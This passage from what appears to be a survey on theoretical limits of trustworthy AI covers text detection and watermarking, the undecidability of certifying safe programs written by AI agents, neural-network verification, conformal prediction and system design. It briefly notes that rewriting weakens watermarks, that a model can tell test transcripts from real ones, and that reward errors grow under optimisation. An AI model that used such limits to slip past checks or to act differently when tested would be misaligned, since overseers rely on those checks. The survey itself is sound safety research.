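3. The area under the sloping part is (1 − TV) × (1 + TV)/2, and the area under the flat part is TV. Together they give 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine texts is 0.2, the area under a detector's ROC curve is at most 0.68. The best detector reaches exactly 0.68 if 20% of machine texts could never come from a person, 20% of human texts could never come from a machine, and the rest look alike. When a detector is used to accuse students of cheating, its performance at low false positive rates matters more than the total area. At a false positive rate of 1%, it can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that plagiarism detection should catch more than 90% at that rate,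 which requires a TV of about 0.89.

The same formula can be used in reverse to calculate the minimum total variation distance (TV) between test and real transcripts from a model's score at telling them apart. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, which requires a TV of at least 0.53.

Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that the distance between human and machine text shrinks as models improve, and they expect detection to become harder. The distance need not shrink to zero, because pretraining makes a model imitate human text but later tuning on a reward can give it a recognisable style.

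Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector often has more than one text. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot, for example, can collect many of its posts. The total variation distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent texts, n, grows. If the distance is 0.2 for one text, it is at least 1 − 0.96^(n/2) for n texts, which is 0.87 for a hundred and 0.98 for two hundred. If it is only 0.02 for one text, it takes about a hundred times as many texts to guarantee the same values.

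This reply is consistent with the limit, which still holds with the larger distance. But it assumes that all the texts come from the same source, which is false for an account whose owner writes some posts and generates others. It also needs more than one text, and a teacher may have only one essay. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports a version for texts that depend on one another, like the sentences of an essay. Detection also requires knowing what the two distributions look like, and human writing varies a lot from person to person.

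### Watermarks

A developer can also make a model's text distinguishable by watermarking it. The model and the detector share secret information, such as a key, that influences which tokens the model picks. *ArcMark* (2026) requires that the watermark leave each token's probability unchanged when averaged over this information.

A scheme by Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner shows how this is possible. For each candidate token, the scheme uses the key to generate a number r between 0 and 1 that looks random. The model picks the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Averaged over all keys, each token is still picked with probability p, but the picked tokens tend to have a high r. The detector recalculates r for every token in a text and averages −ln(1 − r). The average is about 1 for text written without the key, and about 1.5 for text written with it if the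 model had two equally likely tokens to choose from at every step.

*Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adapts this scheme to models that do not have to write from left to right. It proves that the watermark leaves the distribution of the text unchanged if the effects of using a pseudorandom seed are negligible. For a text of L tokens and a detection threshold of 1 + ζ, the probability of a false detection is at most

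m × e^(−L(ζ − ln(1 + ζ))),

where m is 1 if the detector compares the text with the key only once. With a threshold of 1.25, a single comparison gives a limit of 7% for 100 tokens, 0.03% for 300 and about 1.5 in a million for 500.

The detector must also find the watermark when it is there, and how reliably it can do so depends on how much the model's output could have varied. If only one token was possible at each step, the key could not influence the text, and the average score is 1, as for human text. Suppose a model answers a question with "Paris" 90% of the time, and a person who writes "Paris" must have at most a 1% chance of being falsely accused. The detector can then flag "Paris" under at most 1% of keys, so at least 89% of the model's replies go undetected under any scheme.

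Changing the text can reduce this number, but to reach 50%, the model would have to give its preferred answer at most 51% of the time. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (2026) proves a general form of this trade-off for watermarks that also carry a message, such as a user's identity. It gives the lowest possible rate of missed detections for a fixed text length. Lowering that minimum requires accepting more false alarms, letting the watermark distort the text more, or putting less information in the message.

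Rewriting a text weakens its watermark, and people can use models that don't add one. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

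## What mathematical proof can certify

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones an evaluator tests. But several theorems limit what such proofs can certify about programs, even if the checker can read the entire program and knows exactly what counts as safe.

### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

As the first section explained, no program can solve the halting problem of whether any given program eventually stops. Turing's proof uses a program that contradicts its checker:

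1. Suppose a checker always answers correctly.
2. Write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. If the checker answers "stops", the program loops forever. If the checker answers "runs forever", the program stops.
3. Both answers are wrong, so no such checker exists.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI agent and decides which ones may run. Suppose the only rule is that a program must never delete a certain backup. Take any program M and write a new one that runs M in isolation, then deletes the backup if M stops. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever, so a gatekeeper that approved every safe program and rejected all others could solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

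Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that does nothing visible lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Given a program Q that has the property and any program M, we can write a program that silently runs M and then does whatever Q does. This new program has the property exactly when M stops, so a checker for the property would also solve the halting problem. The theorem concerns only what programs do. A checker can still easily tell whether a program's text contains a given instruction.

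### Safe programs that a checker misses

A gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it deletes the backup. But if a safe program runs forever, running it never confirms that it is safe. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and delete the backup if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true.

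For some rules, a gatekeeper cannot reliably confirm violations either. If a rule requires a program to eventually answer every request, for example, a program that has not answered yet may just be slow. Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm that every program in a category belongs there only if each one produces a finite record of events that is enough to establish this, whatever the program does later.

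Every sound checker also fails to certify a safe program that is only slightly longer than the checker. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and deletes the backup if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the checker would have certified an unsafe program. A sound checker therefore accepts none, so the search never ends and the program is safe. Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases are rare unless someone constructs them on purpose.

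### Chaitin's theorem and complex behaviour

In 1974 Gregory Chaitin found a related limit that depends on how much information a string contains. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, but most long strings have almost no shorter description. Fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Yet no fixed, sound proof system can prove that a particular string has very high complexity:

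1. Suppose the system proves "K(x) > 1,000,000" for some string x.
2. Write a program that goes through all the system's proofs in order until it finds one of a statement of this form, then prints the string in it.
3. The program needs only a proof checker and the number one million, which might take 10,000 bits in total.
4. It prints a string whose complexity is therefore at most 10,000, so the proved statement is false and the system is not sound.

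*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies Chaitin's incompleteness argument to AI systems. Let x encode a system's input, its output and a policy, let P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy, and let K(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x. A sound verifier cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x once n is large enough. If a fixed share of strings satisfy P at infinitely many lengths, many of these statements are true, but the verifier cannot prove them.

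Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity, but this does not follow from the argument. The argument concerns the combined statement that x complies and that K(x) is above the threshold, and the complexity claim alone is enough to make that statement unprovable. Suppose a policy requires a car to stay 50 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and x includes a million bits of random sensor noise. A verifier can read the distance from x and prove compliance without knowing K(x). Hasan's conclusion is correct for some policies, such as one that requires a generated program never to delete a backup, but this already follows from the halting problem.

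Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. This saves the verifier from searching for one, but it does not extend what the verifier can certify, because a proof of P(x) can be attached only if the proof system contains one.

### What these theorems leave possible

A gatekeeper can work well without recognising every safe program. Pérez-Acle points out that it needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. For instance, it could accept only programs that lack the delete instruction and cannot change their own code. This rule would reject some harmless programs but never accept a harmful one.

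Developers can build a program and its proof together, choosing a design simple enough to verify. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, behaves as specified. Their proof took about 200,000 lines, and they assumed, among other things, that the compiler and hardware work correctly.

A third option is to limit the program's memory. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it is still running after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. A checker can therefore decide in principle whether the program is safe, but with 300 bits of memory, the check could take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

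A better checker can't always avoid this work. If programs may run for T steps, Pérez-Acle constructs a short program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any verdict that arrives before the time limit is wrong. A checker that is always right therefore needs about T steps for this program, which is no faster than running it in a sandbox. A checker that is faster on every program must give a wrong verdict or none at all on some of them.

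### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use self-reference to argue that an AI system can't have all three properties in their title. They define them as follows:

- An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain.
- A system is trusted by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate. Their trust may come from proofs, tests or both, and it may be mistaken.
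- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The simplest version of the argument considers a system A that always responds.

1. Write a program that runs A on the program's own code to find out whether the program always stops. If A answers "yes", the program loops forever. Otherwise it stops immediately.
2. The answer "yes" would be wrong, so an accurate system never gives it.
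3. If A is accurate, the program therefore stops.
4. People who trust A can follow these steps and conclude that the program stops. A cannot give this answer, so it does not reason at human level.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other properties of programs, such as whether a program enters a harmful state. They also prove a version with a time limit of T steps, in which people who trust A have a short proof that a certain program won't stop within the limit, but A must abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps itself.

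The fourth step is the weakest because the people's proof assumes that A is accurate. Without this assumption, they can prove only that the program stops if A is accurate, and A could prove that too. If A is not accurate, the program may run forever. A second AI system that assumes A is accurate could solve the problem as well as a person. The theorem shows that an accurate system cannot confirm everything that follows from its own accuracy. It doesn't show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that they do.

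### Abstaining without missing the answerable questions

A system that abstains on every question makes no errors but is useless. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how many questions an error-free system can answer. Suppose someone gives a system the code of several programs and asks whether each one prints 0 or 1. The system may abstain if a program prints neither, but otherwise it must answer correctly.

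No system that always responds can correctly say what every program prints and abstain only when the question has no answer. A counterexample is a program that runs the system on the program's own code, prints 1 if the system answers "0", and prints 0 if it answers "1" or abstains. Whether the system answers "0" or "1", it is wrong. If it abstains, the program prints 0, so the question has an answer and the system should not have abstained.

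Imamura applies a theorem of this kind to mathematics. In a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, no system that always responds can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. A system that is allowed to run forever can do so by searching for a proof and a refutation at the same time. The limit also does not apply to simpler theories in which an algorithm can settle every statement, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Imamura acknowledges that the theorem does not estimate how often real language models make mistakes.

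### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

In 2022 Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved that for some problems an accurate and stable neural network exists, but no algorithm can find it. The University of Cambridge reports that more training data would not help.

Suppose a buyer uses an algorithm to choose the cheaper of two suppliers. One charges exactly 1, and the algorithm can approximate the other's price to any number of decimal places. If every approximation is 1.000..., the algorithm has to stop at some point and choose, even though the true price could still be slightly lower or higher than 1. For any single price other than 1, a right choice exists and a trivial program could print it. But no algorithm that must also choose when the price is exactly 1 can make the right choice for all other prices.

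In this example the wrong choice costs almost nothing, so the limit matters only if the buyer needs the exact answer. Colbrook and colleagues' result also depends on the accuracy required. They construct families of problems for which no algorithm can reliably compute a network correct to K digits, but some algorithm can reach K − 1 digits with enough data and K − 2 digits with only a little. They also identify conditions under which algorithms can compute accurate and stable networks.

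### Two sweeping claims

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that five mathematical results make safe, highly capable AI impossible. One is that verifying safety is coNP-complete, so a single counterexample can quickly disprove safety, but no known method is fast in every case. Yao's proof covers systems with m-bit inputs and allowed error rates below 2^−m. He also argues that society will demand error rates of at most one in a billion from powerful systems. At that rate, the proof applies only to inputs of up to 29 bits, and a computer can try all 537 million of them.

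For longer inputs, the proof does not cover failure rates as high as one in a billion. About 3 billion trials without a failure are enough to support that limit if the test inputs match those in use. Yao, however, claims that this requirement becomes intractable for any sufficiently complex system.

Another of the five claimed results is that safe systems have zero volume in the space of possible parameters, so training almost never finds one. The proof assumes that a system's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters. But if a system's margin is above the required minimum, then all systems with sufficiently close parameters are safe too, and they fill a positive volume. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies were safe.

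A third argument assumes that only one of all possible yes/no functions is safe. But a rule that forbids one answer to one question leaves half of those functions safe, and training doesn't pick functions at random.

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, argues that any useful neural network must have unstable behaviour at almost every input. Yao starts from the theorem that sufficiently large networks can approximate any continuous function, including very unstable ones, but then mistakenly treats this ability of the whole family as a property of each trained network. A network of any size whose output weights are all zero is a counterexample, because it gives the same output for every input and is therefore stable.

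Something is wrong with Yao's result, because the formula puts the maximum safe complexity for two-dimensional inputs at about 0.00003 neurons or parameters, which would exclude even a network with a single neuron. Yao acknowledges that networks are useful in practice because typical inputs rarely trigger the predicted failures. This leaves the much weaker claim that networks can fail on unusual or adversarial inputs, which experiments support for many networks.

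### Verifying neural networks

A neural network of fixed size performs a limited number of operations for each input, so the halting problem does not rule out verifying it. But checking every input is usually impossible. If each of the 784 pixels in a small image can stay the same or become one level lighter or darker, there are about 10^374 possible images.

Verifiers calculate limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows how these limits can be wider than necessary, using two numbers, x and y, each between −1 and 1. Both x + y and x − y lie between −2 and 2, so a method that tracks only these ranges concludes that adding the two expressions gives a result between −4 and 4. The result is actually 2x, which lies between −2 and 2. A more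 precise method called CROWN tracks how each value depends on the original inputs.

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If the limits are still too loose, the verifier can consider these two cases separately and calculate tighter limits for each. With 100 undecided neurons, this can produce up to 2^100 cases. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for such networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

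Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that α,β-CROWN, which combines these techniques, came first among seven ranked tools. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong result. When tools disagreed, the organisers could check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they had no equally simple check for a claimed proof.

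*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the practical limit for verifiers at roughly 10 million parameters, beyond which they run out of time or produce bounds that are too loose. By splitting the calculation between two graphics processors, Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed output bounds for a test network with about 1.07 billion weights in one layer. Each processor needed 13.5 gigabytes of memory instead of 26.8. But this network had only one hidden layer, and the experiment measured memory use, not whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything useful. With a related method, they completely proved one property of a much more realistic image classifier from the 2024 competition.

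These results are still far from a safety proof for a language model. The most widely studied property, that small changes to an image do not change how a model classifies it, is easy to state mathematically, but nobody has an equally precise definition of a harmless reply.

A proof may also describe a simplified version of the network. The software that actually runs can behave differently, because it rounds numbers and because a malicious compiler can insert a backdoor after verification. Some verifiers check the actual code, including its rounding, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks with 64 to 512 neurons are at the limit of what these verifiers can handle.

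### Checking a result with less data than learning it

Accuracy on real data is harder to verify by computation alone, because it depends on a distribution that nobody knows exactly. In an interactive proof, a developer with more data or computing power tries to convince a verifier who does not trust the developer. In 2021 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the verifier sometimes needs far fewer examples than learning requires.

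Suppose that no threshold is perfect for the blood-pressure alarm from the section on privacy. The developer picks one at which missed alarms and false alarms each affect 3% of patients, for a total error of 6%. Raising the threshold would not reduce the missed alarms, and lowering it would not reduce the false alarms, so every threshold has an error of at least 3%. The verifier therefore only has to check the two error rates to know that the developer's threshold has at most twice the lowest possible error.

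Verification takes fewer examples than learning when there are many thresholds, such as a different one for each of d hospitals. Learning the thresholds takes on the order of d examples, because each hospital's threshold has to be learned from that hospital's own examples. The verifier can instead test whether a random sample matches the error rates that the developer claims for all the hospitals. This takes on the order of √d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the required accuracy. If constants are also ignored, 10,000 hospitals would require 100 examples instead of 10,000.

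Goldwasser and colleagues also found problems where the developer has to choose inputs and ask for their labels, but the verifier needs only random examples. For another class of problems, they proved that verification takes almost as many examples as learning.

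## Designing systems around known limits

A lower bound holds only under its assumptions, so a designer who wants to avoid the failure has to change one of them. There are four main ways to do this:

- Supply the missing resource. Retrieval gives a model facts that it could not store, and a staff login tells a request screen who is asking.
- Weaken the requirement. A model that may answer "I don't know" can avoid errors on facts it has never seen.
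- Restrict the cases served. A gate that accepts only small changes around a checked starting point can avoid false positives.
- Change who must be trusted. A survey of phone users needs much less noise if they trust the server to add it.

A designer can also reduce the need to trust a server. Homomorphic encryption lets the server compute on data it cannot read, but it is slow. Boddeti reports that an earlier encrypted face recognition system took 1,640 seconds and was 89.6% accurate. CryptoFace, which his group designed for encrypted data, took 220 seconds with nearly the same accuracy.

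### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a guarantee for each case with a guarantee on average. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and doctors want a range that contains the actual stay for 80% of patients. They set aside a calibration set of nine patients whom the model did not train on.

1. They calculate the model's error for each of the nine. In order of size, the errors are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0, 2.6 and 4.1 days.
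2. They add one to the number of patients and multiply by 80%, which gives 8. (They would round a fraction up.) The eighth smallest error is 2.6 days.
3. For each new patient, they report the model's prediction plus or minus 2.6 days.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the nine, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors. It has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, and in that case it is at most 2.6 days. This argument works for any model and any distribution of patients, but a poor model produces wide ranges. For 95% coverage, step 2 would need the tenth smallest of nine errors, so the range would have to be infinite. The doctors would need at least 19 calibration patients for a finite range.

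The 80% is an average over calibration sets as well as patients. The range's true coverage typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points with nine calibration patients, and by 1.3 points with 999.

An average can also hide poor results for some patients. A method with 90% coverage overall might cover 92% of most patients but only 52% of a group that makes up 5% of the population. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) raises this concern and asks whether a method could guarantee coverage for every value of the input. It cites proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that no useful method can do so without further assumptions. The reason is another case of two situations that look alike:

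1. Choose a range of blood pressures so narrow that the doctors' data include a patient from it with a probability of at most 0.1%. Such a range exists if blood pressure is a continuous quantity.
2. Imagine a second population that differs only for these patients. The lengths of their stays are spread evenly between 0 and B days.
3. To cover 80% of these patients in the second population, the method must give them ranges that are at least 0.8B days long on average.
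4. The doctors' data are the same in both populations with probability 99.9%. In the real population, the method must therefore give these patients ranges of at least 0.799B days on average.

B can be as large as we like, so the average length is infinite. If no stay can exceed a year, the range still has to span about 292 days.

Doctors can avoid this result by assuming that patients with similar measurements have similar stays. Methods that rely on this assumption can approach the desired coverage for each input as the data grow. Relaxing the target alone may not be enough, since *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) also cites impossibility results for weaker goals, including ranges for the average or median outcome at each input.

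A practical compromise is to guarantee coverage for groups chosen in advance. The doctors divide the calibration patients by characteristics such as age and sex, then repeat the procedure within each group. For 90% coverage, each group needs at least 9 calibration patients, and even with 99, the true coverage typically varies by 3 percentage points. Sixteen groups of 99 require 1,584 patients. The guarantee does not apply to subgroups, and it can fail if future patients differ from the calibration patients.

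### Measured trade-off frontiers

When two goals conflict, a designer needs to know how much of one they must give up for the other. Boddeti criticises the common practice of adding a fairness penalty to the training loss, choosing its weight and reporting a single result. He proposes plotting each model as a point on a chart, with its accuracy on one axis and its dependence on a sensitive attribute on the other. The best attainable combinations form a curve called the frontier.

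In simple cases the curve has a formula. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 70% of one and 30% of the other have the trait that a model should predict. A perfectly accurate model predicts the trait 40 percentage points more often for the first group. Reducing this gap to g requires making some correct predictions wrong, which limits accuracy to at most 1 − (0.4 − g)/2. The limit is 80% with no gap and 90% with a gap of 20 points.

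For images, researchers have to estimate the curve. Boddeti and his colleagues train an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, Z. They train it to maximise the statistical dependence between Z and the trait while keeping the dependence between Z and the sensitive attribute below a limit α. Repeating this for different values of α traces the curve. The dependence measure detects nonlinear as well as linear relationships, so an encoder can't satisfy the limit just by encoding the attribute nonlinearly.

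More than 100 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, were far from this curve when used without further training, as were most of the supervised models in the first section's cheekbones example. A developer whose model is far below the curve can improve both accuracy and fairness by changing the method. Once a model is on the curve, improving one reduces the other unless the developer changes the data or the requirement.

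The estimated curve shows what one method achieved, and another method might do better. In Boddeti's work on erasing a concept from a model's internal representation, for example, a single optimisation gave scattered, suboptimal results, whereas repeated steps traced a full frontier. Supplying labels for the task the method had to preserve also shifted the frontier considerably.

### The Deterministic Horizon

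*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, proposes a general way to turn limits into design rules. It defines an "impossibility specification" as a limit with a boundary that designers can calculate in advance, a known penalty for crossing it, and a rule for what to do at the boundary. The thesis lists sixteen.

The central one concerns language models that reason step by step. Guo claims that accuracy collapses beyond a certain depth d*, and that no amount of training can move this point. The bound is

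d* = O(L × φ(d)),

where L is the number of layers and d is the width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The function φ(d) lies between √(log d) and log d, and the lower end depends on an unproved hypothesis. The O hides an unknown constant, so the theorem alone gives no number of steps. The design rule is to let the model reason alone up to d*, to add repeated checks up to 2d*, and to use an external tool beyond that.

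Guo tested twelve transformers on addition, checking logical proofs and finding paths on a grid. Each model attempted 2,000 problems per task in three prompt versions. The estimated horizons ranged from 19 to 30 steps and roughly followed the formula 2.74 × ln L × √(ln d), which explained 87% of the variation. The best evidence that architecture matters is that four models with the same shape but different training, including Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, had horizons within one step of each other on every task.

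Ordinary errors could produce the range of 19 to 31 steps that Guo gives for new models, so the range does not establish a ceiling. The theorem defines the horizon as the depth at which a single step's error rate reaches 50%, but the charts mark the depth at which the whole chain's accuracy falls to 50%. A model with a constant error rate of 3% per step reaches that point after 23 steps, and rates between 2.2% and 3.6% produce the entire range. If training reduced the rate to 1%, the model would get to 69 steps.

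The units don't match either. In the theorem, depth is the number of intermediate tokens multiplied by the number of layers, so a single token from the 32-layer Llama-2 7B already has a depth of 32, above the model's measured horizon of 26 to 28.

The proof has two serious gaps. It starts with a capacity proportional to the width d, then drops a factor of about d/log d in an unjustified cancellation. At a width of 4,096, this factor is several hundred. The formula for d* also contains the model's initial error rate per step, which training can lower. Reducing that rate from 2% to 1% would make the horizon about 2.4 times as deep, which contradicts the claim that training cannot move it.

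Guo's fine-tuning experiment recovered only 3.2 percentage points of accuracy at twice the horizon, which suggests that one training method helped little. But the theorem allows an accuracy of about 68% at a depth of 40, ignoring constants, so it is also consistent with a much larger gain. The twelve models were base models with at most 13 billion parameters and no special training in long reasoning. A claim about every possible training method needs tests on models with such training.

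A companion conference paper, *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), more cautiously restricts the claim to tasks that require tracking an exact state, such as rearranging items in a fixed sequence of moves. It estimates that GPT-4o's attention could distinguish about 2^18,425 states, equivalent to 18,425 bits, while an arrangement of 16 items takes only 44 bits to describe. The paper concludes that total capacity "is not the binding constraint" and suggests instead that attention to earlier steps weakens as the text grows.

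Their data do show that errors become more frequent with depth. GPT-4o was 78% accurate at depth 10. With a constant error rate, it would have been 47% accurate at depth 30, but the measured accuracy was 34%. The cause is less clear, because the measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that their model requires, and they did not measure the rest independently. They also fit the horizon to the square root of the width, so doubling the width would raise the horizon by 41%. Under the thesis's formula, doubling a width of 4,096 raises the horizon by 4%.

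The evidence therefore supports a practical limit for particular models on particular tasks, but not a limit set by architecture alone. The advice to use tools has stronger support. In the companion paper, models with tools were 76% to 94% accurate on the rearrangement puzzles, compared with 17% to 42% without them.

### Combining several bounds

Guo also combines limits on reasoning and retrieval. For a chain of n steps, the thesis bounds the reliability of the whole system by

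(1 − ε)^n × q^(n(1 − η)),

where ε is the reasoning error per step, q is the quality of retrieval and η is the share of the retrieved information that the model can use. For an assistant that interprets regulations, Guo uses n = 12, ε = 0.03, q = 0.8 and η = 0.7. The bound is then 31.1%, but the complete assistant was 87.4% accurate on 300 questions.

Guo attributes the difference to fine-tuning and other components outside the formula. Either these components changed ε or q, and the calculation used the wrong values for the complete system, or the measurement contradicts the bound. Also, when the model can use everything it retrieves, η is 1 and the second factor is always 1, so the formula implausibly applies no penalty for even terrible retrieval.

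Multiplying reliabilities also assumes that the components fail independently. Guo acknowledges that this may be false for fine-tuning and retrieval, since both can depend on the same data and fine-tuning can change which passages the system finds. For that pair, the thesis instead uses the union bound. Under this bound, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, however the failures are related.

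### A medical assistant

Suppose a hospital builds an assistant that answers questions about medicines. The hospital uses differential privacy when fine-tuning a language model on patient records, and the model looks up answers in published guidelines. The assistant abstains when its confidence is too low, and a filter blocks hazardous requests.

| Component | Governing limit | Quantity to measure | Assumption the hospital can change |
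|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | Hiding each patient's influence costs accuracy, especially on rare cases | Privacy loss over all of a patient's records, and accuracy on rare conditions | Which knowledge must come from private records |
| Retrieval | A model cannot reliably state facts it never saw or had no room to store | How often the right passage arrives and the answer reflects it | What the external store contains |
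| Abstention | No useful guarantee covers every individual input without assumptions | Share of wrong answers among those given, by patient group | Which groups get their own confidence threshold |
| Request screen | Benign and hazardous requests can look the same | Both error rates, including on disguised requests | What the screen knows about the user |

To use the union bound, the hospital has to define failures that can occur on the same request. Suppose tests of the complete assistant give these probabilities:

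- 0.4% for a wrong answer based on a wrong passage,
- 0.3% for a wrong answer despite the right passage,
- 0.1% for an answer to a hazardous request.

The probability of at least one failure in a request is at most 0.8%. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.798%, so proving independence would barely lower this bound. Over 1,000 requests, the bounds sum to 800%, which is too high to limit the probability of at least one failure, but it shows that the expected number of requests with a failure is at most eight.

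The hospital must convert the privacy parameter ε into the risk of a specific attack, such as guessing a patient's diagnosis, before adding it to this sum, because ε is not a probability. The tests' own chances of error also add up, so if four limits each hold with 95% confidence, they all hold with at least 80% confidence.

Testing components separately can give the wrong error rate for the whole system. Suppose retrieval returns a wrong passage for 2% of questions, each wrong passage leads to a wrong answer, and the abstention rule catches 80% of wrong answers in a separate test. Multiplying 2% by the 20% that the rule misses suggests that bad retrieval causes wrong answers to 0.4% of questions. But a passage about a similar drug may make the model confident, so that the rule catches only 20% of these errors and the actual rate is 1.6%.

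Improving the request screen can raise the assistant's error rate. Suppose the assistant answers 900 routine questions with an error rate of 2% and 100 dosage questions with an error rate of 12%. It makes 30 errors overall, or 3%. The hospital then adds a staff login, and the screen correctly lets through 300 more dosage questions from nurses. The assistant now makes 66 errors in 1,300 answers, or 5.1%, although the model has not changed. The hospital has to recalibrate the abstention rule after changing the screen, preferably with a separate threshold for dosage questions.

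Retrieval can undermine privacy in a similar way. Adding patient records to the store might improve answers about rare conditions, but the privacy guarantee covers only what the model learned in training, so the assistant could copy a retrieved record word for word. Adding more privacy noise in training would not prevent this and would make the model less accurate on those conditions. The hospital could instead keep patient records out of the shared store, or restrict each patient's login to that patient's file.

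The same approach applies to other kinds of learning:

| Setting | Typical limit | Quantity to measure | What a designer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Cases from different classes can look alike | Error and coverage for each group | Add informative measurements, or allow abstention |
| Federated learning | Local noise and corrupt participants reduce accuracy | Differences between honest updates, and the possible share of corrupt ones | Combine updates cryptographically, or vet participants |
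| Generative models | Missing facts and limited memory cause false statements | Wrong answers and abstentions, counted separately | Add retrieval, or reward abstention |
| Reinforcement learning from a learned reward | Errors in the reward can grow under optimization | Distance from the starting model, and quality in fresh human judgments | Limit that distance, cap the reward or collect new feedback |
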